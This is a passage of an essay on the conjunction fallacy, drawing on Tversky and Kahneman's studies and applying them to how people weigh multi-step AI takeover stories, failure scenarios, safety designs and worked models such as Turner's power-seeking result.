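Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether people respect this rule. They described Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old woman who studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice as a student. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five per cent chose the second option, even though every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

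Training in statistics helped, but 36 per cent of graduate students who had taken several courses still made the error when they rated the two statements. Knowing the subject didn't help much. Practising physicians ranked how probable different symptoms were for patients such as a woman with a blood clot in the lung. On average, 91 per cent of them ranked a rare symptom together with a typical one above the rare symptom alone.

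In July 1982 the researchers ran a test closer to how experts argue about AI. They questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability of an event in 1983, and another estimated the probability of the same event together with a possible cause. Students answered a similar question about a flood.

| Event in 1983 | Cause added for the second group | Event alone | With the cause |
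|---|---|---|---|
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations (forecasters) | A Russian invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% (forecasters) | A dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people (students) | An earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |

By geometric mean, the forecasters rated the longer story about Poland more than three times as likely as its final event alone.

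No forecaster saw both versions, so no individual broke the rule. The invasion may also have reminded the second group of a possibility that the first had overlooked, in which case the story helped and the first group's estimate was too low. But the two averages can't both be right, and someone who hears only the detailed version can't tell how much the detail has affected them.

Much of the error seems to come from the causal link between the details. When Tversky and Kahneman asked about a randomly chosen Mr F., 58 per cent of students thought it more probable that he had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. Only 29 per cent made the error when the person over 55 was an unrelated Mr G. A good failure story consists almost entirely of such causal links. Later psychologists objected that words like "probable" have several meanings in ordinary speech, and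 the error becomes much rarer when the question is about numbers of people. That is a reason to ask for numbers, though the forecasters were already giving them.

In *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky applies the finding to futurists and asks how many details they add to their predictions. The finding also applies to pessimists about AI. If a takeover story has ten steps, each 90 per cent likely given the ones before, the whole story is about 35 per cent likely.

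A worked design can also make success seem too likely. Tversky and Kahneman point out that scenarios make a plan's success, which takes a series of likely steps, seem more probable than its failure, which can happen in many unlikely ways. A safety design that needs ten independent parts to work, each with 95 per cent probability, fails about 40 per cent of the time. A reader who has just followed a clear diagram of the design will probably underestimate that failure rate.

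This doesn't undermine Christiano's use of failure stories, because he needs them only to be plausible, not probable. Tversky and Kahneman also thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible. But it is a mistake to use the same story to estimate how likely a catastrophe is. A simple precaution is to write down the probability of catastrophe by any route before reading the story, then ask afterwards how much of that total the story's route could account for.

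### Checking a model before relying on it

**Does the model contain the disputed variable?** Writing each side's position as a value of something in the model helps answer this. That can't be done for the coffee robot, because no setting of $p$ or the penalty represents how often developers get penalties wrong. OpenAI's debate trials did include the disputed variable, since the people playing honest debaters faced errors they couldn't find, and the outcome changed the inventors' view of their own proposal.

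**Would the opposite result have changed anyone's mind?** If a single layer had been able to compute exclusive or, supporters of symbolic AI would hardly have given up their funding. If Turner's count had favoured shutdown, as it does in Dreamland, most people who worry about AI would rightly have blamed the model. When neither side would have accepted the opposite result, the actual result is probably not the reason for anyone's opinion. People answer this question more honestly before they know how the work turned out.

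A worked model can mislead when its scope wasn't stated beforehand or when readers apply the result outside that scope. Turner and colleagues did state theirs, but more people see a paper's title than the caveats at its end. Minsky and Papert had a theorem about single-layer networks and a hunch about multilayer ones, and the official history merged the two. So it helps to check how a citation words the result. "An optimal agent that can observe everything will keep its options open under most arrangements of its rewards" is close to what Turner proved. "Advanced AI will seek power" might also be true, but it needs a different argument.
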